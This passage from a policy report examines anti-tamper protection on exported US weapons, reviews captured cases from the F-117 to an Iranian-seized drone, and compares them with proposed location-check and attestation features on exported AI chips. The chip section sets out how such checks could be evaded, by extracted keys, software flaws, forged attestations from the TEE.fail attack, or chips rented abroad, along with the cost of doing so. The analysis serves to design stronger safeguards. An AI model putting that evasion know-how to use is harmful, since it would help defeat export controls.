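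GAO's *Ukraine* (2024) reported that the Pentagon had not formally assessed whether reports from Ukraine were an adequate substitute for direct observation. The Pentagon agreed to assess this, but in March 2026 its officials were still promising to take the necessary steps. GAO also found that officials sometimes recorded weapons as delivered weeks before they arrived in Ukraine.

None of this proves that weapons reached the wrong hands. Task & Purpose pointed out that the inspector general's first evaluation did not examine diversion, and Defense One (2024) noted that the office had found no systematic diversion of key weapons. Diversion is only part of the concern for anti-tamper, because Russia can also capture a properly recorded missile on the battlefield.

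Monitoring also got worse in Israel, a long-established US military partner. The Pentagon had records for 69 percent of the specially monitored weapons there before the war in Gaza and only 44 percent in November 2024, according to a Defense News report on the inspector general's audit (Noury, 2025). The auditors blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. They warned that adversaries who obtained these weapons would have "firsthand access and knowledge of sensitive U.S. weapon systems technology".

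The audits checked counts and records, so they don't show whether tamper sensors still had power or how often they had given false alarms. The Pentagon may collect that information secretly, but its record with old equipment is not encouraging. Hill (2025) reported GAO's finding that the government does not systematically collect information on how well second-hand American weapons keep working for their foreign owners. Defense officials agreed that the owners would be a good source, but don't routinely ask them.

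### What happens after a tamper event

American staff abroad must immediately report any sign that someone is tampering with a US weapon or reverse engineering it. The report goes to the regional military command, DSCA and the State Department. DSCA gives the incident a number, checks whether the report is credible and gathers more information if necessary. The State Department investigates, decides how the United States will respond and informs Congress when the law requires it.

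The published reporting rule does not list the anti-tamper executive agent as a recipient, even though the 2015 directive makes the agent responsible for identifying tamper events. DSCA may well forward the reports to the agent, but requiring this in the rule would be safer, because the agent's specialists can best judge what an intruder might have learned.

The system for handling violations has had trouble keeping up. In February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 possible violations of transfer terms, of all kinds, GAO reported that September. For many of them, the records didn't show the status of the State Department's investigation. Pentagon staff abroad told GAO that they used "professional judgment" to decide which incidents to refer, according to The Intercept (2025). An officer without technical training can easily recognize a missing rifle as a problem but could dismiss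 a scratched seal or a dead missile as ordinary wear.

Specialists may also find a tamper event hard to recognize. If the hypothetical missile has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year, a buyer with 200 missiles will have about two false alarms a year. One missile with an erased key is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Six or more in one year would happen by chance about once in 60 years if the alarms were independent. But they might not be independent, because one very cold shipment could set off several at once. Investigators would need to know where each missile had been and whether anyone had replaced its battery.

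If the evidence points to an attack, the Pentagon has to decide whether to assume the adversary has learned the secret. Suppose one missile is missing and its seeker algorithm is also in every American missile of that type. The Pentagon could assume the worst and risk paying for new software that nobody needed, or wait for proof that the adversary has read the algorithm, which might not come until enemy decoys start working. The decision should depend partly on how long evaluators expected the protection to last, which is a good reason to keep their test results up to date.

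### The remaining levers

If a buyer has tampered with a weapon, the United States can withhold spare parts. This is most effective when the weapon is complicated and the buyer cannot get the parts elsewhere. It works slowly if the buyer has a large stock of parts, and it stops working once the United States no longer makes them.

Withholding software can have a faster effect. A missile that needs regular updates to deal with new jammers becomes less useful without them, even if every part still works. Withholding new keys could give the United States similar leverage if the buyer depends on it for them. Governments know this, and some will look for a supplier that demands less control. A buyer cut off from updates also has more reason to alter the software on its own.

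The threat of being refused future sales matters most to a government that plans to keep buying American equipment. That threat is credible only if US officials remember past violations, and GAO warned that poor records could lead the United States to share weapons with uncooperative partners. Washington may also be reluctant to punish an ally during a war, when cutting off supplies could do more damage than the tampering did.

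These measures can persuade a buyer to stop, return a missile or let inspectors in, but the buyer's engineers will still know any algorithm they have already learned. The measures also have no effect on an enemy who captured a missile in battle. In that case the United States has to change the software in its own missiles and those of its other customers, preferably before the enemy has finished studying the old version.

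## Captured, copied and altered weapons in the public record

American weapons have fallen into foreign hands many times since the Pentagon issued its first anti-tamper policy in 1999. The protection only starts to matter once someone else has the hardware, so a lost weapon shows that an adversary had a chance to defeat the protection, but not that the policy failed.

It helps to sort the cases by whether the weapon was an export, whether it had anti-tamper protection, who got the hardware, what they learned from it, and how good the evidence is. An adversary defeats the protection only if they get past measures that were in the weapon and extract something those measures were supposed to guard. The protection works if a capable adversary tries and gives up, or takes so long that the secret has lost its value. The Soviet copy of the Sidewinder fits neither description, because the missile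 had no anti-tamper protection.

### Stealth aircraft lost in Serbia, Pakistan and Iran

On 27 March 1999, seven weeks after the memorandum that began the anti-tamper policy, a Serbian air-defense crew used a Soviet missile system from the early 1960s to shoot down an American F-117 near Belgrade. It was the first stealth aircraft ever shot down. The United States had never exported the F-117, and its design predated the policy by almost two decades. Large pieces of the aircraft landed in farmland, and a Belgrade museum put some of them on display.

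It is less certain that China got any of the wreckage. In January 2011 the Associated Press quoted Davor Domazet-Lošo, Croatia's military chief of staff at the time of the crash, who recalled intelligence reports of Chinese agents buying pieces from local farmers. China had just flown its first stealth fighter, the J-20, and a Chinese test pilot denied in state media that it used technology from the F-117. Domazet-Lošo's account is plausible, but it rests on his memory of reports then almost twelve years old. The J-20's shape is weak evidence of copying, since it has smooth curves where the F-117 had flat panels. Chinese engineers may have learned more from the coating than from the shape, because some of the theory behind the shape came from work that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published openly in 1962.

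The second loss came during the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011. A modified Black Hawk helicopter crashed at his compound, and the American troops blew up most of it before leaving. The tail had landed outside the compound wall and survived. Pakistan returned it about three weeks later. That August the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Pakistan had first let Chinese engineers photograph the tail and take samples of its skin. Both countries denied this. If the report was right, the tail's return did little to keep its coating secret, because a laboratory needs only a small sample to analyze a coating.

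Iran captured an RQ-170, a stealth reconnaissance drone, in December 2011, and President Obama publicly asked for it back. Iran later claimed to have reverse engineered the drone and unveiled models that appeared to borrow heavily from its design, according to *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* (Stone and Jeans, 2026). In 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officials described as a copy of the RQ-170.

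The RQ-170 is the most interesting of these aircraft for judging anti-tamper because it apparently entered service after the policy began. Its program should therefore have considered protection, but whether the drone had any is not public. Iranian engineers could copy its shape with measuring tools. Copying its sensors or reading its flight software would have been much harder, and the look-alike models are no evidence that Iran did either. In 2013 Iranian television showed video that it said came from the drone's memory. If that is true, Iran recovered some stored data, but the video doesn't show whether the data had been encrypted.

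Anti-tamper can do little to protect a stealth aircraft's best-known secrets, its shape and coating, because both have to be on the outside.

### The EP-3 and its leaked damage assessment

The best evidence about these losses concerns the EP-3, a US Navy surveillance aircraft that landed on the Chinese island of Hainan in April 2001 after colliding with a Chinese fighter. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and later returned the aircraft in pieces. A team from the Navy and the National Security Agency interviewed the crew, re-enacted their attempts to destroy equipment and examined what China returned. The Intercept made the team's classified findings public in *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China in 2001* (2017).

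The U.S. Navy and NSA's *EP 3 Damage Assessment* rated the damage from losing the encryption equipment as low, meaning that the United States could recover with a normal level of effort. It rated the damage to tactical eavesdropping on China as medium, meaning that recovery would take a concerted effort. Both ratings are for the worst case, in which China fully exploited everything it got.

The loss of encryption equipment did little harm because its designers had expected to lose some of it. Sixteen encryption devices were still on board when the aircraft landed, but the crew had wiped their 128-bit keys. The crew also threw most of the printed keys and codebooks into the sea and tore up the rest by hand. China kept some of the pieces, which experts could probably have put back together. This hardly mattered, because the United States replaced every exposed key within 15 hours except a worldwide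 key for checking that GPS signals were genuine. That key had 250,000 users and took 11 days to replace, and the team found no sign that anyone had misused it in that time.

The designers of the eavesdropping equipment had assumed that the crew would destroy it before anyone could capture it. The crew had no shredder, and the aircraft's ax was blunt. Only one crew member had taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. According to The Intercept, they stamped on laptops and smashed screens, but left the tuners and signal processors, the most important parts of the collection equipment, intact. China got all the data and software on the two most sensitive computers. The investigators concluded that the crew had enough time to throw everything sensitive out of the aircraft, but mostly blamed the military for not preparing them.

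There is strong evidence that Chinese engineers opened the equipment. The team inspected about 300 items for tampering and found signs of intrusion in many, including one that somebody had put back upside down. The team had much less evidence about what the engineers learned. By July 2001 it had seen no change in Chinese communications, but expected that judging how China used the information could take several years.

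The EP-3 case supports the basic idea of the anti-tamper program. Equipment designed to be safe in an enemy's hands exposed much less information than equipment that people had to destroy in an emergency. The investigators drew the same lesson, and suggested encrypting laptops so that a captured one would be useless. The case does not test the program itself, because the EP-3 was not an export, most of its equipment was older than the policy, and the Pentagon's current guidance doesn't count encryption devices as critical program information.

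The United States limited the damage from the EP-3 incident largely by issuing new keys within hours, but it cannot replace a secret algorithm in thousands of missiles that fast. A missile in a foreign depot also has no crew to erase its sensitive data, as the EP-3 did.

### The dispute over Pakistan's Harpoons

The clearest allegation that a buyer altered an American weapon dates from June 2009, when the United States privately protested to Pakistan's prime minister that his country had illegally modified some of its Harpoon anti-ship missiles to hit targets on land, which would threaten India. The United States had sold Pakistan the missiles in the 1980s. The New York Times reported the protest, citing unnamed American officials, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried the story. According to a chronology by NTI, an American nonprofit, an unannounced Pakistani missile test on 23 April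 raised the officials' suspicion.

Pakistan "categorically rejected" the report, Dawn wrote the next day. Pakistan said it had developed the missile itself, according to AFP's *Indian navy chief slams Pakistan missile 'proliferation'* (2009). Robert Hewson, a missile specialist at the defense publisher Jane's, gave this claim some support. He told the New York Times that Pakistan already had more modern land-attack missiles and no longer needed to reverse engineer old American ones. The Times also reported that Pakistan had agreed to let American officials inspect its Harpoons. The result of any inspection does not appear to be public.

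The allegation remains unproven. The American officials may have had secret evidence, such as radar tracks of the test, but they did not publish it, and an unannounced test of a new Pakistani missile could look much like a test of a modified Harpoon.

Even if the allegation is true, Pakistan would not have defeated the anti-tamper program, because the missiles were sold long before the policy and very probably had no protection of the kind it requires. The allegation does show how hard it can be to prevent alteration. The original Harpoon uses radar to find a ship on open water. To make it hit a building, an engineer has to give it a way to navigate to a fixed point. One method would be to replace the American guidance computer without ever reading the original software. Encryption would not stop this. The missile's designers would also have to make the engine and controls work only with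 the original computer, and a determined buyer could try to replace those controls too.

### Western weapons captured in Ukraine

Russia has probably captured more Western equipment in Ukraine than adversaries got in all the incidents above combined. In May 2024 it displayed more than 30 pieces in a Moscow park, including an American Abrams tank and a Bradley fighting vehicle. Little is known about what Russian engineers have learned from the captured equipment.

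Shoulder-fired missiles worry American officials because they are easy to carry away. CNN reported in March 2023, citing four unnamed sources, that Russia had sent captured Javelin and Stinger missiles to Iran, and that the United States expected Iran to try to copy them. The officials did not think the transfers were systematic, and CNN found no proof that Iran had succeeded in copying the missiles. Both missiles entered service before the anti-tamper policy, although newer batches may be better protected than the originals.

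The United States sold TOW anti-tank missiles to the shah's government, and after the 1979 revolution Iran copied them to make its own version, the Toophan. The case is not evidence of how well anti-tamper works, because the policy began twenty years after the revolution.

The war has also shown that a weapon can lose its advantage without anyone taking it apart. The Washington Post reported in May 2024, based on confidential Ukrainian assessments, that Russian jamming had reduced the success rate of Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, to below 10 percent. Russian forces may have studied captured shells, but they didn't need to do so to jam them. GPS signals are weak and their frequencies are public, so a strong transmitter can drown them out. The drop in Excalibur's success rate therefore doesn't show that its anti-tamper protection failed.

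Politico reported in January 2023 that the United States planned to send Ukraine Abrams tanks without the secret armor used on its own. If the tanks were sent without it, Russian engineers can't learn how that armor works by cutting up a captured tank, but the crews had less protection.

### The unexploded bomb in Beirut

On 23 November 2025 an Israeli aircraft dropped American-made GBU-39 bombs on a building in Beirut to kill Hezbollah's military chief. One did not explode. Within days the United States asked Lebanon to hand it over, according to Al Majalla's *Why the US is asking Lebanon for its bomb back*. Al Bawaba's *US presses Lebanon to recover unexploded US-made bomb from Beirut strike* (2025) reported that unnamed American officials feared Hezbollah might take the bomb or that it might reach Iran, Russia or China.

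The evidence that the US asked Lebanon to return an Israeli bomb is fairly thin. The Washington Examiner's *US asks Lebanon to return Israeli bomb to prevent capture* (2025) relied on regional reports and noted that Lebanon had not yet replied. No public evidence shows that a foreign laboratory got the bomb or indicates whether it had anti-tamper protection.

This exported bomb ended up in a third country without any dishonesty by the buyer. Israel used it as intended, and it failed to explode. Any air force that drops enough bombs will leave some intact. If, say, 2 percent of bombs fail, a buyer that drops 5,000 will leave about 100 on the ground, many of them in territory it doesn't control.

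Washington may have wanted the bomb back for reasons unrelated to weak anti-tamper protection. Al Majalla mentions that the bomb could reveal details of warhead engineering and manufacturing as well as guidance. An adversary can cut open a warhead and analyze its steel and explosive even if the guidance software is encrypted. The loss may also have been less serious than the headlines suggested, because Ukraine had already been firing GBU-39s at Russian forces and Russia may well have had some to study.

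### Drones in the Strait of Hormuz

The United States has been at war with Iran on and off since February 2026 and has lost several kinds of equipment there. The largest was an F-15 that Iran shot down in April (Stewart and Alaa El-Din, 2026, *US special forces rescue second F-15 airman from Iran*). Wreckage of an ADM-160, a small missile that acts as a decoy against enemy air defenses, turned up in September (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026, *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying*). No public evidence shows that Iran has learned anything secret from either.

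Iran has heavily publicized its capture of a Dive-LD, a 19-foot underwater drone made by the American company Anduril, near the Strait of Hormuz in early September. The Pentagon replied that the drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier. A spokesperson quoted in *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (Ali and Brock, 2026) said it was an older model that collected no sensitive data and had no classified sonar or radar. The Pentagon has a reason to play down the loss, but its statement deserves some weight because Iran has the drone and could embarrass the Pentagon by displaying any classified sonar it found.

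Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute, told Stone and Jeans that the drone's software had built-in defenses, but that Iranian engineers "could definitely reverse-engineer the mechanical systems". This is one of the few public comments on the protection inside a particular captured system. Clark is an outside expert and gave no details, and "built-in defenses" might mean ordinary cybersecurity rather than anti-tamper. Farzin Nadimi, an analyst of the Iranian military, expected the drone to help Iran improve its own designs. Copying a hull or a propulsion system could do that even if the software stayed secret.

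Iran's Revolutionary Guards said on 22 September that they would begin reverse engineering a captured US underwater drone, according to Press TV's *Iran to begin reverse-engineering captured US underwater drone* (2026). Five days later they claimed to have captured a second underwater vehicle, a Remus 600. In November Ali Balali, an adviser to the Guards, said engineers were working on American weapons captured in 2025 and 2026, according to Sputnik's *Iran Uses Captured US Weapons as Sample for Own Developments* (2026). The Guards also claimed to have taken control of several MQM-170s, small drones designed as practice targets, and landed them safely. All of these outlets belong to the Iranian or Russian state, and Balali offered no evidence of progress.

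### The cases compared

| Case | Export? | Anti-tamper? | Who got it | What they learned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-117, Serbia, 1999 | No | Very unlikely, since the design predates the policy | Serbia, reportedly China | Unknown, perhaps the coating | Strong on the loss, weak on China |
| EP-3, China, 2001 | No | Keys could be erased; the crew had to destroy the rest | China | Eavesdropping software and methods | Strong, from a leaked official inquiry |
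| Harpoon, Pakistan, 2009 | Yes | Very unlikely, since the sale predates the policy | Pakistan, the buyer | Allegedly how to make it hit land targets | Unnamed officials; Pakistan denied it |
| Helicopter, Pakistan, 2011 | No | Unknown | Pakistan, reportedly China | Unknown, perhaps the skin | Strong on the loss, weak on China |
| RQ-170, Iran, 2011 | No | Unknown | Iran | The shape, perhaps stored video | Strong on the loss and the shape, weak on the rest |
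| Javelins and Stingers, Ukraine, since 2022 | Yes | Unknown | Russia, reportedly Iran | Unknown | Unnamed officials |
| GBU-39, Lebanon, 2025 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Press reports of the US request |
| Dive-LD, Iran, 2026 | No | One analyst mentions software defenses | Iran | Unknown, perhaps mechanical design | Strong on the loss, only claims about the rest |

None of the eight systems in the table was an export with both confirmed anti-tamper protection and good evidence of what the adversary learned. Five were in American hands until they were lost, and the Harpoons are the only ones a buyer may have misused. The public record therefore contains almost nothing about the case that most worries designers of exported weapons, a buyer secretly taking missiles apart in its own depot.

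### Copies made from documents and bought parts

A foreign weapon can look like an American one without anyone having dissected the original. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in California to conspiring to hack into American defense contractors. The Justice Department said the conspirators stole data on the C-17 transport and several fighters. China's Y-20 transport looks much like the C-17. If the stolen files helped the Y-20's designers, no protection inside a finished C-17 could have prevented that.

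Adversaries can also buy parts. U.S. Navy and NSA investigators noted that components of one encryption device on the EP-3 had been for sale on popular internet auction sites. A buyer could study the electronics indefinitely without the political trouble of capturing an aircraft. China already had some insight into American eavesdropping before the EP-3 incident, from spies in the 1980s and 1990s and from North Korea's seizure of the USS Pueblo in 1968.

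These other sources make it hard to say what an adversary learned from any one loss. If China had changed its communications in late 2001, the reason might have been the EP-3, an earlier spy or an upgrade it had already planned. The investigators expected this difficulty. A copy is better evidence that someone took the original apart when it reproduces small details that are not in the drawings, such as a repair made on the factory floor, but outsiders rarely get to take the copy apart to check.

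### Why successes and failures both stay hidden

A laboratory studying a captured missile has no reason to announce that it has given up, and announcing a success would only prompt the United States to change the software.

The public therefore sees mainly the failures that lead to a visible copy, so the number of such copies is weak evidence of how strong the protection is.

| | Weak protection | Strong protection |
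|---|---|---|
| Captured weapons studied | 100 | 100 |
| Protection defeated | 80 | 10 |
| Share of defeats that become public | 5% | 40% |
| Defeats the public sees | 4 | 4 |

The share of defeats that outsiders see might be low if adversaries mostly use what they learn for jamming, and higher if they mostly build copies. An outsider who sees four defeats can't tell whether the protection fails 80 percent of the time or 10 percent. Outsiders also don't know how many weapons have been captured.

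Public boasts are weak evidence of whether the protection worked. Iran would probably have announced that it was reverse engineering the Dive-LD whether its engineers had read the software or only measured the hull. A state that had broken the protection might prefer to say less. Outsiders also cannot rely on the US government to correct the record. According to CBS News, the Navy's published account of the EP-3 incident did not assess the damage. The public learned the ratings only because Edward Snowden leaked them. Similar assessments may exist for the RQ-170 and the helicopter. They could answer most of the questions in the table, but if they were published, adversaries would also learn which of their efforts had succeeded.

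Officials with security clearances can see more, but their evidence is also incomplete. The EP-3 team could look for Chinese fingerprints on the equipment only because China gave it back. If an adversary keeps a missile, intelligence agencies have to watch for indirect signs, such as new jamming that works suspiciously well against it.

### How far the cases support each side

A defender of the program can point out that none of these cases shows anyone extracting a secret from a weapon known to have had anti-tamper protection. The best-documented foreign gains were shapes, mechanical designs and eavesdropping software, none of which the program had protected. On the EP-3, equipment designed with capture in mind was far better protected than equipment that relied on the crew to secure it. Adversaries have also had more than twenty-five years and many opportunities to produce an undeniable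 example of defeating anti-tamper protection.

A critic can answer that there is no public example of the protection holding, either, and that the government asks taxpayers and foreign buyers to pay for something whose results they can't see. The critic might add that the government's own behavior suggests limited confidence in the protection. Obama asked for the RQ-170 back, Washington wanted to recover the bomb in Beirut, and in 2022 the Navy sent a ship and a helicopter to stop Iran from towing away an unmanned boat, according to Stone and Jeans.

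Recovering hardware can make sense even if it is well protected, because anti-tamper is only meant to delay an adversary and can't hide a coating or the steel in a warhead. Asking for a bomb back also costs little compared with redesigning it. The critic's argument about how much the program covers is stronger. Many of an aircraft's most valuable secrets are in its shape and materials, and thousands of exported weapons are older than the policy. In both cases, the Pentagon has to rely on keeping the hardware away from adversaries or replacing the technology before they can use it.

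The cases are much less informative about how strong the protection is where it exists. For example, they give little basis for judging whether the software in an exported missile would stay secret for two years or twenty.

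## What carries over to governance features on AI chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but once a chip is in a foreign data center, the owner can open it as easily as a foreign army can open a missile. Some lawmakers and researchers therefore want AI chips to have governance features, which are functions built into a chip to enforce or verify a rule on its use. The closest parallel in the anti-tamper program is its effort to stop buyers from altering weapons, since a chip's owner would mostly want to switch the feature off.

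### Chips that report, prove or expire

The simplest proposal is for chips to report their location. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 125 miles per millisecond, so a reply that takes one millisecond in total came from at most about 62 miles away. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can hardly speed it up. Someone who extracts the key can cheat by putting it in an ordinary computer near the landmark.

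Other proposals would have a chip prove what it ran. Many processors can already produce an attestation, a signed statement of their configuration and the software they have loaded. Showing that a data center has not trained a model above a certain size is much harder, because a verifier has to combine records from thousands of chips and be sure that none are missing.

A third kind of proposal would give each chip a renewable license, so that it would slow down or stop unless it regularly received a new signed permission. A chip that only reports its location still works after a smuggler disconnects it, but a licensed chip would eventually slow down or stop.

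In January 2024 two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and RAND, published early reports on governance features for AI chips, including licenses. In a series of papers in 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple described a more ambitious research design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It would put a separate security processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-responding enclosure, to check the chip's work against agreed rules. It is called flexible because the parties to an agreement could update the rules later. The design is much like the sealed security modules that banks use, but it would have to keep up with a far faster chip.

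### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The bill closest to becoming law, the Chip Security Act, is much more modest and is meant to detect smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the text might come out within days, so the final wording may differ from the version below.

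The bill's sponsor, Huizenga, offered that version to the House in June as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-center chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a periodic inspection, a statement by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, a location check using a landmark server, or something else that Commerce finds convincing. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

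The amendment would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a location check that needs new hardware, or a feature that stops a chip from working outside an approved area. An earlier Senate bill from 2025 would have required built-in location checks within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, already has a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that buy its chips and rent out their computing power, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delay, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

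Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. It also cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from mainland China, but not two nearby towns on either side of a border.

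There is now less dispute about whether chipmakers can do what the bill asks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in an interview with MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but the company's new requirement for neoclouds makes his account more believable. He plans a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a license to operate.

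### A missile and a chip compared

| | Exported missile | Exported AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | Mostly a secret, such as the seeker algorithm | Mostly a rule on where the chip is or what it does |
| Attacker's time and access | Up to thirty years in the buyer's own depot | Several years of useful life in the owner's own data center |
| Number of units | Perhaps a few hundred per buyer | Often thousands in one building |
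| Price of one | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars or more | Typically tens of thousands of dollars |
| Network contact | Little or none in storage | Usually constant, but the owner can cut it |
| Inspection | A yearly count for the most sensitive weapons | Visits, network checks or both |
| Sales leverage | Spare parts, updates and future sales | Newer chips, software and support |

Network contact is the chip's greatest advantage. A landmark server can check every chip daily rather than once a year, and the manufacturer can send out a software fix when someone finds a flaw. But a smuggler can disconnect a chip and keep using it without the fix.

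Disconnection is at least detectable. If 500 chips in a Malaysian data center stop replying, someone can ask the owner to show the chips. Huizenga's text allows Commerce to require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country. It allows reasonable time to repair the mechanism first, since most chips that stop replying will probably have broken down or lost their connection.

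Chips are easier to inspect than exported weapons in one respect, because thousands of them sit in one building and can't easily be moved while in use. But the bill's wording has a weakness familiar from weapons monitoring. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations.

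Chipmakers currently have strong leverage over customers because demand for chips exceeds supply. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a report that neoclouds must disclose their customers before Nvidia allocates them chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covers another report, that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring program to become official partners. Chipmakers have less leverage over a front company set up for a single purchase, which has little to lose, than over a company that expects to buy every year. Their leverage will also weaken if other suppliers catch up.

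### One break or thousands

Opening one missile can reveal the seeker algorithm that all the others share. A smuggler with 10,000 AI chips, however, wants to use every chip, and opening one to disable its location check frees only that chip unless the smuggler learns something that works on the rest.

Suppose developing a way around a location check costs $5 million. Using it on each chip then costs another $3,500 if it requires physical work, including the value of the chips that technicians ruin, or another $1 if it exploits a software flaw.

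| Chips to free | Cost per chip, physical work | Cost per chip, software flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $8,500 | $5,001 |
| 10,000 | $4,000 | $501 |
| 100,000 | $3,550 | $51 |

The software flaw makes the location check almost useless at large scale. Physical work is a better obstacle, but if each chip costs $30,000, a determined buyer might well pay another $3,550 per chip. Labor could be a bigger problem for the smuggler. If each chip takes a technician two days, unlocking 100,000 chips would take about 900 technicians a full year, which would be hard to hide.

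Designers therefore gain more from forcing attackers to repeat their work on every chip than from making the first break very hard. Each chip needs its own key, so that extracting one key helps an attacker with only that chip. A registry of keys would also help officials notice if the same key was used by two chips or in two places. Huizenga's text lets Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and user but does not require it. Rehman argues that the record should be required, and the arithmetic supports this.

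Separate keys do not protect against every shared weakness. Every chip of one model probably runs the same firmware, the built-in software that would answer the landmark server. The manufacturer also signs updates to that firmware, and an attacker who stole the signing key could make thousands of chips accept a false version. The Infineon flaw went unnoticed through about 80 evaluations, so a shared weakness can last a long time even in products that experts have examined.

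Some ways around the rules don't require defeating a chip's protections. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data center, and a location check will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. According to Faisal, in November 2026 Commerce began requiring licenses for foreign data centers that supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. A location check can't enforce that rule, because officials need to know who is using the chips.

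### Physical attacks on confidential computing

Proof of what a chip ran usually relies on confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while a processor works on it and uses attestation to show an outsider that this protection is on. Cloud customers use it to hide their data from the company that owns the servers. A regulator might use it to check what the owner's chips ran.

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They put a small device between a server's main processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The processors encrypted the same data at the same memory address the same way each time, which left patterns in the traffic. The researchers used these patterns to recover secret keys, including some that Intel processors use to sign attestations. Their equipment cost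 less than $1,000.

The weakness was in the server processors that work alongside AI chips rather than in the AI chips themselves, but Nvidia's confidential computing depends on both. The researchers showed that they could use forged attestations to make an AI job appear to have this protection when it did not. Two related attacks on an older kind of memory also appeared that autumn, one using a device that cost about $50.

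Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed the technology to resist such physical attacks. That is reasonable when a trustworthy cloud company guards the servers, but not for a governance feature, because whoever controls the building may be the one who wants to cheat. Anti-tamper engineers assume that the attacker owns the hardware and has plenty of time.

These attacks required physical access to a particular server and control of its software, so they don't show that smugglers could free 10,000 chips. But if the verifier didn't check which machine each attestation key belonged to, attackers might need to steal only one key to vouch for work on many other machines.

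### The cost across a million chips

A chipmaker can spread the fixed cost of protection over many more units than a weapon program can. The costs below are hypothetical and assume a chip that sells for $30,000.

| Feature | Fixed cost | Cost per unit | Total per chip, 10,000 chips | Total per chip, 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check in software | $50 million | $2 | $5,002 | $52 |
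| New security circuit | $300 million | $50 | $30,050 | $350 |
| Circuit plus tamper-sensing enclosure | $300 million | $1,000 | $31,000 | $1,300 |

A security circuit that would double the price of a chip in a small production run adds only about 1 percent in a large one, so chipmakers can afford much more design work and testing than most missile programs can. But in a run of a million chips, every extra dollar per chip adds $1 million, so the enclosure, at $950 per chip, would add $950 million.

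Lost performance could matter as much as the cost of added parts. If a governance feature slows a $30,000 chip by 1 percent, the owner loses roughly $300 of computing power per chip, or $300 million across a million chips. False alarms are also more disruptive when thousands of chips work together, because one stopped chip can interrupt a job running across many others. In a data center with 100,000 licensed chips, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per chip per year would stop about three chips a day.

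No official estimate exists of what the features themselves would cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) put the government's administrative cost at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mainly for the equivalent of ten more employees at the Commerce bureau that handles export controls. That averages $2 million a year, about a quarter of what the anti-tamper executive agent had in 2004. Ten people might be able to write the regulations and process licenses, but they could hardly test every chipmaker's mechanism as well.

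### What chip rules can borrow from the weapons program

Designing protection in early matters even more for chips than for missiles, because nobody can add a circuit to a finished chip. A software location check can work on chips already in foreign data centers, but only if their owners install it. The bill starts with techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, which is sensible for a quick start, but stronger protections have to be designed into chips years before they reach customers.

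Huizenga's text gives Commerce up to two years to study improvements and up to two more to require them. Rehman objects that four years is far too slow, given how fast AI is advancing. The objection is convincing for software, but four years may be about right for a new circuit, though only if chipmakers start work before Commerce requires it.

The bill's testing schedule is weaker. Commerce would have to estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale, which is a valuable figure, and report to Congress in unclassified form, with an optional classified annex. But the report would be due two years after the bill becomes law, a year after the first mechanisms become compulsory. A weapon, by contrast, can't leave the United States until evaluators have finished testing its protection. Commerce could follow the same order for chips by paying independent laboratories to attack each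 mechanism before accepting it. The laboratories could buy all the samples they needed.

The bill would bar the export of a covered chip without a mechanism. Commerce could waive the requirements, but only after consulting three other departments and giving Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed analysis. The anti-tamper directive, by contrast, doesn't specify who may grant an exception. But under the bill, Commerce would both choose the mechanisms and judge whether they work, a conflict of interest much like the Air Force's over its own weapons.

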